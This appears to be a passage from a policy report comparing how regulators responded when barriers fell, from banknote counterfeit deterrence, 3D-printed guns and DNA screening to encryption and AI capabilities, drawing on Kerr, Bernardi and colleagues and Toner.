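The Council had warned about this in reports from 1985, 1987 and 1993. Digital equipment produced less than 1% of the fake notes detected in the United States in 1995, but 54% in 2005. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police reported that less than 2% of fakes in Canada came from traditional offset presses. Yet the value of fakes that Americans accepted stayed at roughly $40 million to $50 million a year, so home printers seem to have largely replaced the presses instead of adding to their output.

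The US Treasury began adding security features to banknotes in 1990. In 1996 it issued a redesigned $100 note with a watermark and colour-shifting ink, which scanners and printers reproduce badly. Officials also taught cashiers and the public what to look for.

Central banks meanwhile worked with the makers of the machines. Currency News, a trade publication, traces their cooperation to a study group on colour copiers and scanners in the early 1990s. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of leading industrial countries, authorised a system to deter counterfeiting on personal computers. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which runs the system, says that the technology prevents computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected note, and that several leading manufacturers adopted it voluntarily. GCN (2004), a government technology news outlet,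 reported that Adobe had put it in Photoshop and that the central banks had asked the company not to publicise this. Many colour copiers also had the technology.

*Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025) gives two sets of figures. The first comes from the Federal Reserve, which looks for fakes among the notes that commercial banks send in. The second comes from the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting.

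| Fiscal year | Suspected fakes per million $100 notes checked | Value of all fakes passed in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 56.7 | |
| 2000 | 41.3 | $39.7 million |
| 2004 | 21.1 | $43.4 million |
| 2008 | 17.3 | $64.1 million |
| 2012 | 12.3 | $80.6 million |
| 2016 | 11.4 | $81.6 million |
| 2020 | 8.4 | $99.6 million |
| 2023 | 7.6 | $102.0 million |

The detection rate for $100 notes fell by 87% between 1996 and 2023. Some of that drop may be because commercial banks got better at removing fakes before sending notes on. The Secret Service figures, which don't have that problem, show a smaller improvement. The value of fakes passed grew to about 2.5 times its earlier level while the amount of currency more than quadrupled, so fakes per dollar of currency fell by roughly 40%.

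Judson also estimates that about one note in 80,000 in domestic circulation is fake, compared with one in 10,000 in an official estimate based on 2005 data. Part of that difference comes from new evidence that most fakes last only about a month before someone detects them.

Judson acknowledges that nobody can say how much each measure contributed. The timing suggests that the redesign contributed more, because the detection rate had already fallen by 63% by 2004, when the central banks introduced their system for personal computers. *Joint Federal Reserve and Treasury Report Highlights U.S. Efforts* (2003) linked a marked decline in counterfeiting to the 1996 notes.

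Criminals in different countries could buy the same scanners, but counterfeiting rates varied widely, which also suggests that design and policing mattered. In 2005 a specialist from De La Rue, a banknote printer, estimated for the National Research Council that there were 5 fakes per million notes for the dollar, 65 for the euro, 160 for the pound and 1,000 for the Canadian dollar. The dollar's average is low partly because so many notes are $1 bills, but even the $100 note had only about 30 fakes per million.

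### Why it worked for money

Only a few large companies made colour copiers and popular image-editing software, and blocking copies of money lost them almost no sales. The images to block were few and fixed, and central banks could put a digital watermark that machines could recognise in the artwork. The government owned the design and could change it as copying improved. The National Research Council expected that casual counterfeiters would eventually reproduce anything printed flat, and proposed moving security features into the material of the note.

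Gun printing does not meet these conditions well. A few companies sell most consumer 3D printers, but hobbyists also build their own. Gun parts have no fixed set of shapes, and no government can put a watermark in designs that strangers publish.

DNA falls in between. Hundreds of companies supply it, but far fewer make benchtop synthesisers. Known pathogens are a fairly stable set for software to recognise, until AI tools redesign their proteins. Nobody can alter a natural virus to make it easier to spot, but Google DeepMind has proposed a watermark that would make proteins from cooperating design tools easier to spot.

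A failure rate that counts as a success for banknotes could also be disastrous for pathogens. A fake $20 note has to get past a cashier, then a bank and often the Federal Reserve, and whoever holds it when somebody notices loses $20. But when fake Canadian $100 notes reached 300 per million, as many as 11% of merchants stopped accepting the note.

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* page states that the counterfeit deterrence system does not track users and that independent tests confirmed this. New York and California could reasonably require that gun-blocking software not track users and that independent tests confirm it.

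### Six ways to respond

Regulators can move the checkpoint to a step that is still hard to avoid. Congress did this when it put cold medicines used to make methamphetamine behind the counter, and exam bodies did it when they brought candidates back into test centres. This works if wrongdoers have no other route, but they often do. When it fails, the usual reason is that they switch to another route, as methamphetamine makers did.

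Building the check into the machine suits products made by a few companies, provided the machine can reliably recognise a forbidden job. This approach tends to fail gradually, because older machines stay in use and false refusals push honest customers towards equipment without the check.

Officials can control something by its function only if they can easily determine that function before any harm occurs. This is fairly easy with recreational drugs but disputed with DNA. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that lists will probably miss AI-generated agents over time and recommends that suppliers rank orders by what the sequences do. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) states that function still can't be predicted reliably. Both could be right, since a rough prediction may be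 good enough to pick orders for human review but not to reject them automatically. Function-based rules typically fail when enforcement falls back on a list, as it largely has with chemical weapons inspections.

Feldman and colleagues would rather screen the person, and propose three tiers of customer checks for biological AI tools, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. Edward You, a former FBI agent who worked on the 2010 guidance for DNA suppliers, gives this idea some support in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). He recalls that the guidance's drafters developed lists of sequences but did much less to understand customers' intentions.

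Screening people works only as well as who someone is predicts what they will do. It can shut out honest people who have no institution behind them and admit people with good credentials who intend harm. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and that scientist would presumably have passed any such check.

Governments and companies can also delay the spread of a capability, as governments do with export controls and Anthropic did by restricting Mythos Preview. The delay helps only if defenders use it to prepare before a rival supplies a substitute. When this approach fails, it is usually because nobody prepares or because officials keep defending the control after the substitute has arrived.

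The last option is to drop the control, as the United States mostly did with encryption in 2000. This makes sense when its intended targets can easily get round it and it mainly burdens everyone else. Officials are likely to drop a control too late, and its effects can outlast it, as they did with weak encryption.

Redesigning a banknote changes the target and leaves the counterfeiter's equipment alone, so it fits none of these groups. Patching software and stockpiling vaccines are similar responses. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that biological capabilities once limited to state programmes are spreading, and that the United States should invest in detecting and responding to outbreaks as well as preventing them. Such investment is appealing because it would also help in a natural pandemic. But Bengio and colleagues caution that current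 efforts to make society resilient to AI are uneven and largely untested.

### How long the responses took

The table covers ten cases. It takes some judgement to decide when a barrier visibly fell and which official response was the main one. The lag is the difference between the calendar years of those two events.

| Case | Barrier visibly fell | Main official response | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
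| Counterfeiting by copier | 1985: first warning from the National Research Council | 1996: redesigned notes | 11 |
| Guns with little metal | 1986: alarm over the Glock | 1988: Undetectable Firearms Act | 2 |
| Strong encryption | 1991: release of PGP | 2000: end of most export controls | 9 |
| Viruses from synthetic DNA | 2002: live poliovirus | 2026: certified suppliers for federally funded buyers | 24 |
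| 3D-printed guns | 2013: Liberator files | 2026: New York and California laws | 13 |
| Unlisted relatives of fentanyl | 2016: start of the period GAO compared | 2018: temporary ban on the whole family | 2 |
| Unlisted nerve agents | 2018: Salisbury attack | 2019: new entries in the treaty's schedules | 1 |
| Remote exams | 2023: GPT-4 passes a simulated bar exam | 2026: accountancy exams return to centres | 3 |
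| Remote identity checks | 2023: banks begin reporting more suspected deepfakes | 2025: NIST guidelines | 2 |
| Shortage of skilled hackers | April 2026: Mythos Preview | June 2026: export order on newer models | 0 |

Six of the lags are three years or less, and the other four are nine or more. Most of the quick responses came from bodies that already had the power to act, such as the DEA, NIST and the members of the chemical weapons treaty. Congress also moved quickly on undetectable guns, but its law required nothing new from any gunmaker. DNA screening and gun-blocking printers were harder because they needed technical standards and the cooperation of private companies. Banknotes don't fit this pattern, since the Treasury controlled the design and still took 11 years.

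Some of the dates are debatable. The lag for synthetic DNA would shrink from 24 years to 8 if the voluntary guidance of 2010 counted as the main response, and the lag for banknotes would shrink from 11 years to 5 if the first new features, from 1990, counted. The metal barrier also had not really fallen in 1986.

The short lags in all five cases since 2016 also do not show that regulators are getting faster. A barrier that fell in 2023 cannot have a lag of more than three years by 2026, and the table leaves out barriers that regulators have not yet dealt with. Speed isn't a good measure of success either, since the fastest response, the June 2026 export order, lasted less than three weeks.

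### Kerr on restoring the old balance

*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) describes how American courts respond when technology upsets the rules on police searches. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and seizures. Kerr, a law professor, begins with an imaginary "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools, and the rules give the police a certain amount of power. New tools then change how much power the same rules give the police. The telephone helped criminals plan crimes without meeting in public, and the flashlight helped police search in the dark.

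Kerr's theory is that when police power grows or shrinks, judges try to return it to roughly its earlier level by tightening or loosening constitutional protection. Kerr takes no position on how often they succeed.

In one of Kerr's examples, the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that police need a warrant to point a thermal imaging device at a home, at least where the technology is "not in general public use". The rule contains an implicit barrier, because it depends on such devices being uncommon. Within a decade simple versions were selling for about $50, and Kerr was no longer sure that police needed a warrant.

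Kerr advises courts to wait until a technology has settled. The Supreme Court ruled on telephone tapping early, in 1928, and took 39 years to correct what Kerr considers a mistake. Waiting also leaves room for legislators, who can revise their rules more easily than courts can. Justice Antonin Scalia called that kind of caution "indefensible" in a 2010 case, arguing that judges must decide the disputes in front of them.

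Slobogin (2012), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that Kerr's theory does not easily explain many of the Court's cases and offers little help with the hardest new ones. According to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr cites two later rulings on digital evidence as proof that the Court has adopted his method.

The theory is about judges and the police, so applying it to regulators stretches it. But the 1988 gun law and the new banknotes both look like attempts to restore an earlier balance, and the banknotes seem to have improved on it. With encryption, however, the government lost much of its ability to read private messages and eventually relaxed its controls. Regulators seem more willing to restore the old balance when doing so places little burden on honest users.

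The case for waiting is also weaker outside the courts. A court can eventually correct a bad ruling on searches, but a regulator who waits too long on pathogens could not undo the deaths from an outbreak. Still, the June export order lasted only a short time, which suggests that hasty rules cause trouble too.

### Bernardi and colleagues on adapting to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) examines what society can do once an AI capability has spread. It traces harm through a chain in which somebody develops a capability, it becomes available, somebody uses it dangerously, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Many AI safety measures act on development and availability. The paper argues that these measures will become less practical as training gets cheaper and more developers can build a given model, and that they block good uses along with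 bad ones.

Adaptation covers the later steps. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, defence stops the use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. With banknotes, a copier that blocks the copying of notes is an example of avoidance, and a watermark is an example of defence. There is almost no remedy, because Americans who report a fake note must surrender it without compensation. The National Research Council suspected that many people therefore don't report fakes, which would make the official counts too low.

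Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. They say it can come late even when some people understand the problem, because too few others do, institutions lack the capacity to act, or countries fail to coordinate.

Limited capacity explains the longest lag in the table better than ignorance does. Government advisers recommended a purchasing rule for synthetic DNA in 2006, 20 years before the current policy. Agencies did not finish the standards and tests for the 2024 framework.

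The framework is hard to test because almost any response fits somewhere in it and it does not predict how long adaptation will take. It is more useful as a checklist, particularly for the last part of the cycle, measuring whether a response worked. Regulators often fail to do this, as with the fentanyl order. Banknotes are unusual in having nearly 30 years of consistent figures.

### Toner on using the delay

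In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed a way to use the time before a dangerous capability spreads. She starts from the observation that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. A capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

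Rules aimed at the most advanced systems can focus on a few large developers. But a rule meant to keep everyone from obtaining an AI system with one fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, would have to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land came under scrutiny because of the traces in ordinary soil.

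Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. Governments should use it to prepare, for example by protecting power grids, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. Short delays in releasing models would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts of what the next models will be able to do. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun.

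Judging by the table, a two-year buffer would be about long enough for a body that already has the power to act, but far too short for anything like the printer laws or the DNA policy. By late 2026, openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so the buffer is shorter than Toner's couple of years. Either preparation has to start before the capability exists, or companies have to prepare without waiting for a law.

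The private warning about AI-redesigned proteins is encouraging because screening companies used it to update their software in time. But that depended on the companies being few and willing to cooperate, which is not always the case.

Toner concedes that the strategy might fail. Rapid progress could bring several new threats at once, or a new technique could make models already downloaded much better at hacking. A longer delay would help if anyone could enforce it, but Toner argues that an indefinite one would become steadily more intrusive and less effective.

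### Barriers that held

All these cases involve barriers that fell or seemed about to. Researchers have much more reason to study barriers that fail than barriers that hold, so these cases make barriers look weaker than they are.

Nuclear weapons are a counterexample. The Livermore experiment suggested that outsiders could design a bomb, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* attributes the partial success of nuclear controls to enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. It also stresses that these controls required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. A barrier can hold because a government puts great effort and money into maintaining it, but it is then no longer entirely implicit.

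Some warnings of collapse also look exaggerated in hindsight. In 2007 the National Research Council expected image software to give casual counterfeiters the skill of a computer graphics specialist within five to ten years. Software has improved that much, but the detection rate for fake $100 notes kept falling. This doesn't prove the warning wrong, because warnings like it were partly why the Treasury kept improving its notes.

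The table therefore cannot show how often barriers fall, and it is a poor basis for predicting that the remaining ones will. It is better evidence of how long regulators take to respond once a barrier has fallen, although it may omit cases where they acted early enough to prevent a visible collapse. A fairer test would start with a list of barriers that somebody wrote before knowing which would fail. The Council's early reports come close to this for banknotes, but nobody appears to have done it across different fields.
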